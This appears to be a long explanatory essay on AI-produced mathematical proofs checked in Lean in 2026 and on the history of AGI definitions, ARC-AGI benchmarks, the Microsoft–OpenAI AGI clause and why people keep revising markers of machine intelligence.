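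Computers can do most of the work of checking a proof, but people have to judge whether the formal statement matches the intended theorem. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. It looks right, but it is false in Lean, which counts 0 as a natural number, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would accept the statement as meaningful but reject any proof of it. A mistake that made a hard theorem easy to prove would be more dangerous, because Lean would accept the proof.

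The proof of the Riemann hypothesis did well on all four questions. The hypothesis's formal statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, where experts had examined it. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that dozens of people compiled Alpöge's 17 million lines of code, and that two tools confirmed it proved exactly the library's statement. Several independent checkers also accepted the proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes writing one of these checkers after AI systems had found a string of faults in the kernel and other checkers. His checker comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

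A Lean certificate is evidence for an accompanying paper only if the two match. Buzzard found that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. The code for the Poincaré disproof does prove that an exotic sphere exists, but GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) notes that the papers claim there are infinitely many.

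Checking a proof also does not explain why the theorem is true. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge tried to turn his proof into prose but gave up on the text, which ran to more than 250,000 pages and which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop."

### What mathematicians made of it

Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards the Unique Games Conjecture for many years. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), her husband, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, published her messages from the night the paper was released. She found the paper so badly written that she needed AI's help to read it, and its central construction struck her as "alien craziness". But she also called the construction completely new and thought there was a lot to learn from it. Few people knew the earlier attempts as well as she did, so her judgement is strong evidence against the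 idea that AI only rearranges what people have already written.

Others questioned how hard the theorems had been. *AI, Math, the document-drop* (Gasarch 2026) quotes Tristan, a commenter on Aaronson's blog, who wrote that if an autocomplete could produce such a theorem, "one is entitled to wonder how intellectually demanding the enterprise was". That argument would work if the machine had found an easy route that everyone had overlooked, as Wang did for the Logic Theorist's theorems, but Moshkovitz's account suggests the opposite. Tristan also said that his own field, algebraic geometry, still needed genuine creativity. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared six weeks later and, on Tao's first look, drew on much of arithmetic geometry, a neighbouring field, according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

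A more common response was that mathematics had always been about understanding. The Fields medalist Peter Scholze complained that two record-breaking elliptic curves had come with equations but no explanation, unlike an earlier record set by two people, so "we didn't learn anything really". In Xena's *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026), Buzzard admits that a few years ago many mathematicians would have said that the biggest prizes went to whoever proved the hardest theorems, but he rejects the accusation that they are moving the goalposts.

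The record partly supports him. William Thurston argued for the importance of understanding in a 1994 essay, *On proof and progress in mathematics*. He thought the controversy over the computer-assisted proof of the four colour theorem came less from doubts about its correctness than from a wish to understand it. So understanding as a criterion is older than the AI proofs. It was never the only criterion, though, and the Clay Institute promised its million dollars for a correct solution, whether or not it was illuminating.

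People often fail the test of understanding too, and mathematicians have long relied on theorems that they could not explain. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow remembers checking every step of a difficult proof as a graduate student in 1985. When his adviser asked for the intuition behind it, he "had nothing". He later gave up on fully understanding some of the most important proofs in his field and trusted their authors.

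Some theory faculty want to use understanding to judge each other. Fortnow's *How Will We Judge?* (2026) describes a statement in which they recommend that hiring committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards and question the candidate on them more thoroughly than before, perhaps at a blackboard. This adds understanding to the hiring standard, but in a form that anybody can test, and a language model could be given the same interview.

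Choosing the questions may be another human part of mathematics. Moshkovitz imagines a mathematics that would be "heavenly" for people with vision and creative ideas, which AI would help them check and carry out. People posed all of the autumn's famous problems and provided some of the direction. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Most of OpenAI's October results, by contrast, came from a single prompt, so people often did little after choosing the problem. Solving Valiant's problem does not test whether a model could pose a question as fruitful.

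In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), Aaronson attacks the "neverending shell game" in which people dismiss each new AI achievement and name another that would impress them. He says that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that AI solving a Millennium Problem was a reason to panic. This is a recollection, so it cannot show that any particular critic changed position.

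In 2022, Fortnow wrote that AI was a long way from filling in the details of his informal proofs and verifying them. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he revises that forecast but keeps the same standard, admitting that he "failed to imagine" that within five years AI would also be finding the proofs.

### What is still open

P versus NP asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Checking a proposed group takes 44,850 quick look-ups, one for each pair, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is much faster than trying every group of 300. Thousands of other problems, including finding the shortest tour of a list of cities, are equivalent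 to this one, so a fast method for any of them would solve them all.

VP ≠ VNP does not settle whether P = NP, because a computer can work on a number's individual digits as well as add and multiply. Fortnow believes that P ≠ NP and expects no proof in his lifetime, "by man or machine". A proof would have to show that every possible fast method fails, and he sees no good approach. He compares using language models for this to getting many cavemen to cooperate on reaching the moon. He has also said that a proof needs new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own. A machine could prove him wrong, and he says he would be happy if one did.

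A reader named Patrick replied that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of research in months, and that someone a few hundred years ago could have said the same about the Kepler conjecture. That conjecture concerns the densest way to pack spheres. Proving it also required ruling out every possible arrangement, which Thomas Hales did in 1998. Patrick's argument is a good reason to doubt Fortnow's confidence about a whole lifetime, though it is no evidence that a proof is close. Aaronson had lowered his own confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after AI refuted a stronger, related assumption, and VP ≠ VNP brought it back to 96%. He wrote "Who the hell knows?" about when a proof might come.

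Work on the Navier–Stokes problem without an external force was also unfinished in late November. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had announced a solution, but Tao described the written proof as incomplete. OpenAI's model had also failed to solve more than nine in ten of the problems the company had given it by October.

In early December, one of the two proofs of the Poincaré result had still not been formalised in Lean. It relies on "lasagna modules", which Kim Morrison helped to invent as a research mathematician. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (2026), Morrison joked that without Lean the argument might be nonsense, then posted a plan for formalising it and invited readers to use their AIs to fill the gaps.

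## General intelligence as the marker, 1997–2026

A program that excels at chess, Go, conversation or proof may be useless at the others. Since the late 1990s, many researchers have therefore judged machines by how many different things a single system can do or learn to do. They call a machine with a human range of abilities artificial general intelligence (AGI).

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper the physicist Mark Gubrud wrote for a conference in November 1997, six months after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. Gubrud described systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", reason with general knowledge, and can do any industrial or military job that would otherwise need a human mind, from running a mine to planning a battle. They did not have to be conscious. He cared about whether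 machines could replace people because he feared an arms race between countries whose factories and armies no longer needed human workers or soldiers.

The term spread through a book on machines with broad abilities that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel was editing around 2002. He thought its working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence" without knowing of Gubrud's paper. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel explains that he avoided "strong AI" because John Searle had already given it a philosophical meaning, and because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed insulting to the makers of Deep Blue. He liked that the new term echoed the "g factor", the general ability that intelligence tests try to measure, but conceded that "no real-world intelligence will ever be totally general".

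Burnell and colleagues quote the definition in Goertzel's book, which includes learning to solve problems that the system did not know about when it was created. Gubrud's definition had required a machine that could do people's jobs. Most later disagreements about AGI go back to this difference between doing jobs and learning to solve new problems.

Deni Ellis Béchard's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* (Scientific American, 2025) attributes the rise of the term to people raising the standard whenever a machine met it. That explanation does not fit Gubrud, who was thinking about war, and it fits Goertzel only partly, since he wanted a name for a kind of research. Béchard is more persuasive about the range of abilities people now expect of machines. His examples include doctoral-level mathematics, prizewinning fiction and fortunes on the stock market, and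 hardly anyone could manage all three.

### Chollet's argument

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, gave the fullest argument against judging machines by single tasks. He pointed out that nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, with an ability they could have used to learn many other skills. A chess program may have no such ability, because its makers can give it skill through built-in knowledge or unlimited training data. He concluded that the only skill that demonstrates intelligence in a machine is learning new things across a broad range of tasks.

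He therefore defined intelligence as efficiency at acquiring skills. In simplified form, a system that reaches a given standard at a task earns

difficulty of generalising ÷ (built-in knowledge + experience)

and its intelligence is the average over many tasks. Difficulty of generalising means how far the task lies from anything the system has met before. Suppose two programs reach the same standard at a new card game with a difficulty of 10. The first had 10 units of built-in knowledge and 90 of practice, so it earns 0.1. The second had 10 of each and earns 0.5. By this measure the second is five times as intelligent, although it plays no better. OpenAI Five, with its enormous amount of practice at Dota 2, would do very badly.

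Chollet used the argument to answer people who complain of the AI effect. In his view, they mistake the intelligence of the researchers who wrote a chess program for intelligence in the program. This is a better reason than most to give chess less weight as a test of intelligence, because it explains why playing well is evidence of intelligence in a person but not in a machine. Chollet still accepted that performance is the right measure when people simply want the task done, as with ENIAC's firing tables.

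Chollet made the argument in 2019, when no program could handle nearly as wide a range of tasks as a person, so it was not an excuse made up after a general system had beaten people. John McCarthy had also wanted machines to handle tasks they had never seen. Chollet went further by publishing a test that a later machine could pass.

### ARC puzzles

His test is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Here is an invented puzzle, smaller than most, in which letters stand for colours and dots for empty squares.

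| Example 1, before | Example 1, after | Example 2, before | Example 2, after | New grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R · · · | · · · · | G · · · | · · · · | B · · · |
| · · B B | · · R R | · · · · | · · · · | · · R · |
| · · B · | · · R · | · Y · · | · G · · | · · R · |
| · · · · | · · · · | · Y Y · | · G G · | · · R · |

The shape takes the colour of the corner square, and the corner square disappears, so the answer is a blue bar. Solving it requires only ideas that young children have, such as objects and colours. Every puzzle has its own rule, so it is hard to get a good score by practising on old ones.

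The first two versions consist of static puzzles like this. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, has 135 small games without instructions, so a player has to experiment to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning.

| Version | People | Early AI result | Later AI result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, 2019 | Average about 64% | About 20%, 2020 | 87.5%, OpenAI's o3, December 2024 |
| ARC-AGI-2, 2025 | Average about 60% | 24%, best contest entry of 2025 | Close to the maximum by spring 2026 |
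| ARC-AGI-3, 2026 | Baseline set at 100% | 0.5%, Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.7% or 99.9%, GPT-6 Astra |

Soon after ARC-AGI-3 appeared, ddxgz noted with surprise in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap* that GPT-5.5 had scored only 0.43%. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that September, and ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reported two scores for it in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, where a model carries forward only the notes it writes, and 99.9% with OpenAI's own software, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next.

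ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should manage with the notes alone. But people remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so the second set-up is arguably closer to the conditions human players had.

To set the human baseline, the foundation tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. In one run with OpenAI's software, Astra needed fewer actions than this on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many. Because the baseline leaves out players who gave up, it is harder to beat than a typical participant. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the second-best player on each level originally set the standard, which was harder still and could be distorted by a single lucky run. The change helped machines as well as people, but it could account for only a small part of a rise from under 1%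 to over 60%.

Astra was also expensive. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817, or at least $139 a game, depending on how many of the 135 games it covered. Human players cost about $13 a game before bonuses.

The foundation had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than machines, and it admits that Astra proved this wrong. It still does not call Astra AGI, which is consistent with its statement when it launched the test that a top score would not prove AGI. The test's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. For the next version, the foundation is considering how to test whether AI can improve itself and innovate without a set goal. Most people would probably fail such tests, so the tests would no longer measure the gap between machines and ordinary human ability.

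### Three definitions applied to one model

| Source of the definition | What a system must do | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | Work with great autonomy and outperform people at most economically valuable work | Fails if physical work counts, and unproven for office work |
| Google DeepMind's levels, 2023 | For "Competent AGI", match the median skilled adult at most mental tasks | Plausible but not properly measured |
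| ARC Prize, following Chollet | Acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person | Succeeds in small games, unproven elsewhere |

The charter does not specify which people a system must outperform or whether "most" refers to tasks, hours or wages. It also does not exclude physical work. If 45% of paid work, to use an invented figure, took place entirely on computers, a model that beat everybody at all of it would still fall short of "most". METR's *AGI*, a briefing by an organisation that evaluates AI systems, avoids this problem by counting only non-physical work, but it requires expert quality and the ability to handle projects that last months.

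The evidence for Astra comes largely from demonstrations. Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Astra laid out a circuit board, formatted a contract and drafted a tax return. The demonstrations show that it can do these tasks, but not how often it succeeds or how it compares with people who do them for a living.

On DeepMind's scale, AlphaGo is highly skilled but "narrow". *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) places the general models of 2024 at "Emerging", the lowest rung of AGI, just below "Competent". An "Emerging" model performs at about the level of an unskilled person. Astra does far better than that at much professional work, so the old classification looks too low for it. Settling this would require tests across the whole range of mental tasks. Burnell and colleagues divide that range into ten faculties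 and find that existing benchmarks poorly cover attention, learning, social cognition and awareness of one's own thinking.

The rule for combining results also matters. Burnell and colleagues treat a score below the human median in even one faculty as a significant weakness, while DeepMind's levels require a system to meet the standard only on most tasks. A system that beat 95% of people in nine faculties and 30% in the tenth would pass under DeepMind's rule and fail under Burnell's. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object that DeepMind's scale classes systems only as "narrow" or "general". *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes their alternative, which has five degrees of generality.

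### The academic case on each side

Those who think AGI has arrived can argue that people count as generally intelligent without excelling at everything, so denying AI the label demands more of a machine than of any person. One model can now converse, write software and answer specialist questions, and AI has proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Béchard adds that human abilities are uneven too, and that people overlook this because they have made themselves the standard.

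There are two objections to the claim that models have general intelligence. The first, based on Chollet's argument, is that a model trained on much of the internet may owe all its skills to that data rather than to general intelligence. The second is that models have particular weaknesses. *A Definition of AGI*, a 2025 paper with 33 authors, compared models with a well-educated adult and found them badly deficient at storing long-term memories. A clever employee who forgot each day's work would still be hard to call competent. Astra's success at the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 weakens the first objection but not the second, because the benchmark does not test whether a player remembers a game a month later.

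Aguilera Briones's *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many tasks. The claim passed only under definitions based on performance. It failed under DeepMind's levels, the 33 authors' tests of memory and reasoning, and Chollet's definition. Economic definitions could not settle it without evidence that AI was replacing workers. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, and because the evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, Chollet's definition might now give a less clear answer. A more lasting problem is that "many tasks" lets the claimant choose which tasks count, however demanding "a well-educated adult" sounds.

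Wording can also move forecasts by decades. Aguilera Briones cites surveys of experts in which the median date for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than workers was 2047, but the date for full automation of labour was 2116, although the two descriptions sound nearly equivalent. Recent progress may have made both forecasts out of date.

### The clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

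For nearly seven years, the definition of AGI also had commercial consequences. Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019 and received rights to its technology, which it would lose if OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how this condition changed. The charter's definition of AGI was too vague for a contract. In December 2024, *The Information* reported that the companies had agreed in 2023 on a financial definition, under which OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

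That figure is easy to check but has little to do with the range of a machine's abilities. A program that did one very lucrative thing would qualify, while a machine equal to any person would not if its owner could not make money from it.

Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and that Microsoft worried about a premature announcement. On 28 October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration. According to Microsoft (2025), if the panel approved one, OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft, and Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last until 2030. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last through 2032 either way. The companies needed outsiders to judge the claim because they had opposite interests in the verdict, but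 the announcement included no criteria for the panel to apply.

The arrangement lasted six months. On 27 April 2026 Microsoft (2026) announced that the revenue payments would continue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Willison concluded that the AGI clause was no longer in effect.

### "Welcome to the AGI era"

Some people outside the AI companies have announced that AGI has arrived. The economist Tyler Cowen called OpenAI's o3 AGI in April 2025. George Hotz's title *AI is Now Smarter than Me* makes a different claim, comparing AI with Hotz himself, a far more precise human standard.

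Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made the most prominent declaration at the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. He told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, left users to decide whether Astra qualified, and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era." Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and "a mission concept or spiritual concept", no longer a contractual trigger. Besides giving demonstrations, OpenAI cited an improved result on the gaps between prime numbers and record scores on tests in biology, chemistry, medicine and physics.

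A month later, Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported objections from independent researchers and benchmark makers. They said that Astra's scores depended on engineers heavily tuning its prompts, and that inflated laboratory figures and opaque testing hid how reliable Astra was.

The complaint about prompts matters for a claim of generality, because if engineers have to rewrite the instructions for every test, some of the model's range is due to them. The complaint is weaker against the ARC-AGI-3 result, because ARC Prize's standard set-up is the same for every company's model, and Astra still scored 62.7% where its predecessors scored below 1%. The complaint about opaque testing applies to scores that OpenAI produced itself. Burnell and colleagues recommend secret questions and outside auditors for this reason.

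Reliability is the most serious objection, since the charter requires autonomous work. Small error rates add up over a long job. With a 1% chance of a mistake at each step, a model would complete a hundred-step job without error only about 37% of the time. People make mistakes at about the same rate but often notice and correct them. A fair comparison would therefore cover whole jobs, including corrections.

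### Proponents who adjust the definition

People usually accuse critics of shifting the standard, but supporters can do it too. The evidence that OpenAI did so is mixed. Willison found the charter's definition unchanged since at least March 2019, so the company did not rewrite it for the launch. But Brockman did not apply it. The charter's test is whether a system outperforms people at most valuable work, while he told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel" that the AGI era had begun. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, printed the charter's wording beside his announcement, and nothing in the evidence OpenAI offered shows that Astra meets the definition.

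The private definition of AGI as $100 billion in profits differed from the public one for years. DeepMind's scale also lowers the requirement in one respect, because it applies the term AGI to systems that only match an unskilled person, although DeepMind says openly which level it means.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has questioned whether the term AGI is useful. *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era* (Hermes, 2026) quotes him as calling it "an irrelevant marketing term" a few days before the launch, though the post comes from an account named "hermes-bot" and is weak evidence for his exact words. Siegler also thinks that AGI has become a marketing term and that OpenAI had nothing to lose by using it. OpenAI had been in that position only since April, because a formal declaration in the six months before then would have gone to the panel.

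## Why the markers are revised

In 1948, before any computer could play chess, Alan Turing explained why people might refuse to call a machine intelligent. In "Intelligence as an emotional concept", the last section of his report "Intelligent Machinery", he wrote that how intelligent something seems depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. He argued that if we can explain and predict its behaviour, we feel little temptation to imagine intelligence. One person might therefore call a machine intelligent while another, who had found out its rules, would not.

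Turing had tried a version of this with chess. One person played against both a human opponent and a "paper machine", a person who worked out each move by following written rules. He reported that the player might find it quite hard to tell them apart, and that playing such a machine felt like pitting one's wits against "something alive". *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* finds both the ELIZA effect and the AI effect in these remarks. It suggests that Turing wanted ordinary people as interrogators in his imitation game partly because he expected experts to explain the machine's intelligence away.

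Around 1970 the American computer scientist Larry Tesler put the AI effect into one sentence. People usually quote it as "Artificial Intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet", but Tesler corrects this on his website's *CV* page to "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". The misquotation is about the name of a research field. Software that reads print or recognises speech once counted as AI, but most people now consider it ordinary software. Tesler was describing people who define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, and who must therefore find another name for whatever a machine or an animal can do. He did not offer the sentence as a definition.

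Pamela McCorduck observed the same habit in *Machines Who Think*, her history of AI. Whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as playing good draughts, critics replied, "that's not thinking". Krašovec (2025), in *The AI effect today*, takes her remark to mean that the denial always comes after the machine's success. In a later essay, McCorduck attributed the resistance to a generation of Western intellectuals who "took their identity mainly from their intelligence". She thought they had grown too old to press the point. The arguments in 2026 over GPT-6 Astra and AI proofs suggest that younger people are now making the same objection.

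### Knowing how it works

Turing's remark implies that a machine seems less intelligent once people understand how it works. Garry Kasparov had a similar experience in February 1996, in the first game of his first match with Deep Blue. The machine pushed a pawn to a square where he could easily capture it. In *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, Kasparov called this "a wonderful and extremely human move" that he had thought no computer would make. He later learned that Deep Blue had calculated far enough ahead to find that it would win the pawn back, and he wondered whether the move still counted as intelligent.

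Learning how a machine works can be a good reason to revise one's view of its intelligence. Spectators who found out that a man was inside the Turk were right to stop crediting the automaton. Hao Wang's fixed procedure for proving theorems in logic showed that those theorems needed less insight than people had supposed. But explaining how a machine works does not always show that it lacks intelligence. The AI critic Kate Crawford explained AlphaGo's surprising moves as "statistical analysis at scale". Krašovec answers that one could equally say Lee Sedol's brain was only firing neurons. Crawford's description is accurate, but she would need a further argument to show that statistical analysis cannot amount to intelligence.

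Understanding a program does not always make it less impressive. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter knew the principles behind EMI, a program by the composer David Cope that writes music in the style of a chosen composer. It chops up that composer's pieces and reassembles them. Each fragment has to fit its neighbours and come at a point in the new piece similar to its place in the old one. In *Sounds Like Bach*, Hofstadter writes that he would have paid little attention to EMI if he had only read about its design, but playing one of its pieces on the piano shook him.

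Turing's explanation also doesn't fit modern neural networks well. People dismiss language models as "autocomplete", though nobody can predict a model's answer by working through its billions of weights. Perhaps a one-word description is enough to make people feel that they have found out the rules. If so, that feeling affects their judgment more than actual understanding does, and it is a poor guide to what the machine can do.

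### Defending what is human

Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, psychologists at Stanford University, noticed that people discussing AlphaGo's victories tended to turn to what AI could not yet do. They suspected that these people were defending their identity. Psychologists have long argued that groups define themselves by contrast with other groups, and AI might now be one of those other groups.

*In an Age of Ubiquitous AI, What Does It Mean to Be Human?* (Simmons, 2023) describes five studies with 5,111 participants in all. The first used a list of 20 human attributes. Ten were things that AI also seemed able to do, such as using logic, using language and remembering. The other ten seemed distinctive to people, such as holding beliefs, being moral, feeling love and having a sense of humour. About 200 people rated how capable humans and AI were on each attribute. They rated humans higher on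 all 20, but the gap was small for the first ten and large for the others.

In the main test, about 800 people read either an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about the remarkable attributes of trees, then rated how essential each attribute was to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes higher. Further studies tested other explanations, such as participants guessing what the researchers hoped to find. In the last study, simply mentioning AI's advances was enough to produce the effect.

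Santoro and Monin call their result the AI effect, but it differs from what the term usually means. Participants who read about AI gave more weight to attributes that machines seemed to lack. Santoro and Monin had also expected them to rate logic and the other shared attributes as less essential, but they did not. This fits critics who respond to a machine's success by asking for a further quality, but it does not support the idea that people demote the task itself.

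The ratings were also about being human, and someone can think love is essential to humanity without considering it a form of intelligence. In their summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Santoro and Monin add that participants read the articles in the months before ChatGPT made language models familiar. People who now use such models every day may react differently.

Experiments on art come closer to a judgment of ability. In *Defending humankind*, Millet, Buehler and colleagues (2023) reported four experiments with 1,708 participants. People liked the same artwork less, found it less creative and felt less awe when the researchers labelled it as made by AI. The difference was larger among people who believed that only humans can be creative.

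Millet and colleagues conclude that people mark down AI art to protect the belief that creativity belongs to humans. But someone who already believed that only people can create may be applying that belief, not revising it, when they rate an AI picture as less creative. Many people also care where a picture came from, and value an original above a perfect copy. To show that people revise their standard, researchers would have to record what participants counted as creative before and after they saw a machine's work.

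Machines that seem human can also lower people's opinion of other people. Kim and McGill, in *AI-induced dehumanization*, found that when virtual assistants and robots showed social and emotional abilities, people credited them with something like a human mind. Their opinion of real people, including employees, then fell towards their opinion of the machine, and they treated people worse. The effect was weaker when the machine had abilities no human has, or when it seemed clever but not emotional.

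Those exceptions may explain how both findings can be true. Santoro and Monin's participants saw AI as a reasoner without feelings, which made human feelings stand out. Kim and McGill's machines also imitated feelings, so the contrast disappeared. If so, emotionally fluent chatbots could reduce the tendency that Santoro and Monin found, but neither pair of researchers tested that.

### Intelligence and awareness

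Krašovec, who teaches at the University of Ljubljana, has a different explanation, based on the neuroscientist Michael Graziano's theory that awareness is a simplified model of attention that people use to predict their own and others' behaviour. He argues that because people experience their own intelligence through this model, they find it hard to imagine intelligence without awareness. He adds that they also attribute awareness to almost everything, including puppets and toys, which causes no trouble at a puppet show because everybody knows it is a game.

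People feel that if they admit a machine is intelligent, they must also admit that it is aware. They are sure that it isn't aware, so they deny that it is intelligent. Krašovec therefore expects people to become less willing to call machines intelligent as the machines become more capable. Users adored ELIZA, which understood nothing, whereas people ridiculed the Google engineer Blake Lemoine when he said that a far more capable language model was sentient.

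Enthusiasm and denial have usually appeared together, however capable the machines were, so the history of these claims does not follow that pattern closely. In 1946 some newspapers called ENIAC a brain, while Douglas Hartree protested against the word. Eighty years later OpenAI's president welcomed people to the "AGI era", while other researchers objected.

Krašovec's main example is AlphaGo. He writes that before 2016 people thought a machine could not win at Go because the game required creative intuition, and that afterwards they treated Go as just a game. He names James Bridle, Meredith Broussard, Crawford, and Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri as critics who discounted the victory.

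| Critic | Statement about AlphaGo or Go | Reason for discounting it |
|---|---|---|
| Broussard, 2018 | AlphaGo is not intelligent because "It has no consciousness" | Lack of awareness |
| Gray and Suri, 2019 | Go has fixed rules, and life is more complicated | Narrow task |
| Crawford, 2021 | The program ran statistics on millions of games | Method |
| Bridle, 2023 | Go belongs with chess in a "narrow domain of puzzles" | Narrow task |

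Only Broussard gives the reason Krašovec's theory predicts, which is that machines lack awareness. The other critics give reasons unrelated to awareness. Krašovec is right that Broussard's conclusion does not follow, because a thing can lack awareness and still solve problems intelligently.

The example also doesn't show that any of these critics changed position, because Krašovec quotes nothing they said about Go before 2016. He takes the earlier view from other people, partly from a book published three years after the match. Go did lose standing as a marker, but the people speaking before and after the match may have been different. Lee Sedol, who had praised Go's subtlety before he lost, did not belittle the game afterward.

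Krašovec defines intelligence as the ability to make autonomous decisions that suit an environment the system senses. He counts neural networks as intelligent but not the early AI programs that people once admired, because those only applied preset rules. However, he chose this definition after neural networks had succeeded, and it is vague. A thermostat senses a room's temperature and turns on the heating at the right moment, but whether it does so "autonomously" depends on what the word means.

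His advice to stop using the human mind as the only measure is more useful than his account of why people use it. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) also allows for intelligence unlike ours, asking whether chatbots are intelligent "in the same way as we are or otherwise". It links humanity's greatest achievements to communities that share knowledge through written language, so a contest between one person and one machine seems an incomplete comparison.

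### When success stops being a sign

Psychology can explain why someone might want to revise a marker, but it cannot show that the revision is wrong, because a person can have a selfish motive for a correct belief. The case for revision is that a marker is a proxy, something easy to observe that stands in for something harder to observe. Playing chess well is evidence of a person's other abilities only if people without those abilities seldom play well.

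The invented figures below show how a proxy can fail. Suppose that one in ten people, and one in ten programs, has broad ability.

| | Succeed, with broad ability | Succeed, without it | Share of successes with broad ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people | 50 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 53% |
| 1,000 programs | 90 of 100 | 810 of 900 | 10% |

Success at this task raises the chance that a person has broad ability from 10% to 53%. For a program the chance stays at 10%, even though the programs do the task better than the people, because engineers can build programs that succeed at it and can do little else.

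Deep Blue was a program of this kind. In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, written after the 1996 match, Davis pointed out that Deep Blue could not say what checkmate is, or whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one. It could only "generate a next move of extraordinary quality". Any person who plays at that level could answer both questions immediately. These questions were a direct test of whether the link between chess and wider understanding held for this machine, and it did not.

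Defenders of the machines reply that critics usually notice that a task is a poor sign of broad ability only after a machine has mastered it. Part of this delay is unavoidable, because nobody could know that a narrow program would beat the world champion until someone had built one. But the delay becomes harder to excuse each time, because anyone who has seen calculation, draughts and chess fail as signs of broad ability has good reason to expect the next single task to fail too, and should say so in advance. François Chollet did this in 2019 when he argued that skill at any single task does not show that a machine is intelligent.

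The proxy argument also weakens as machines become more general. It works against Deep Blue because Deep Blue could only play chess. A language model that explains checkmate, drafts a contract and solves an unfamiliar puzzle has passed the kind of check that Davis proposed. A critic can still object that much of its skill comes from its training data, but not that it is limited to one task.

### Who said what beforehand

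Krašovec is wrong that denial always comes after a machine succeeds. Geoffrey Jefferson demanded in 1949 that a machine write a sonnet, Hubert Dreyfus described the limits he saw in 1965, and John Searle published his argument about understanding in 1980, all before a machine had met their standards.

When reporters asked about Deep Blue in 1996, Searle repeated his claim that intelligence requires consciousness and added a new argument. In *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, a *New York Times* story carried by *The Spokesman-Review*, he called chess mathematically "trivial" because both players have perfect information, and contrasted it with football and war. Machines have since beaten professionals at poker and StarCraft II, in which players hide information from each other. His argument about perfect information has therefore lost its force, but his argument about consciousness is unchanged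 since 1980.

The same story shows that proponents can relax a standard, just as critics can tighten one. Herbert Simon admitted that his 1957 forecast of a computer chess champion had been wrong, and that he had not understood how much brute force would contribute. But he still said, "I would call what Deep Blue does thinking." In 1958 he and his colleagues had tried to write a program that played as people do. Now he accepted one that played differently, arguing that it also discarded useless moves and judged positions, though in different proportions.

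The computer scientist Drew McDermott had mocked flattering names for programs in 1976. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997), he recalls telling his students after Deep Blue's 1996 match that it would be many years before computers could challenge the best humans. He admits that he was wrong, and remarks on how many people were "rushing to assure us" that Deep Blue was not intelligent.

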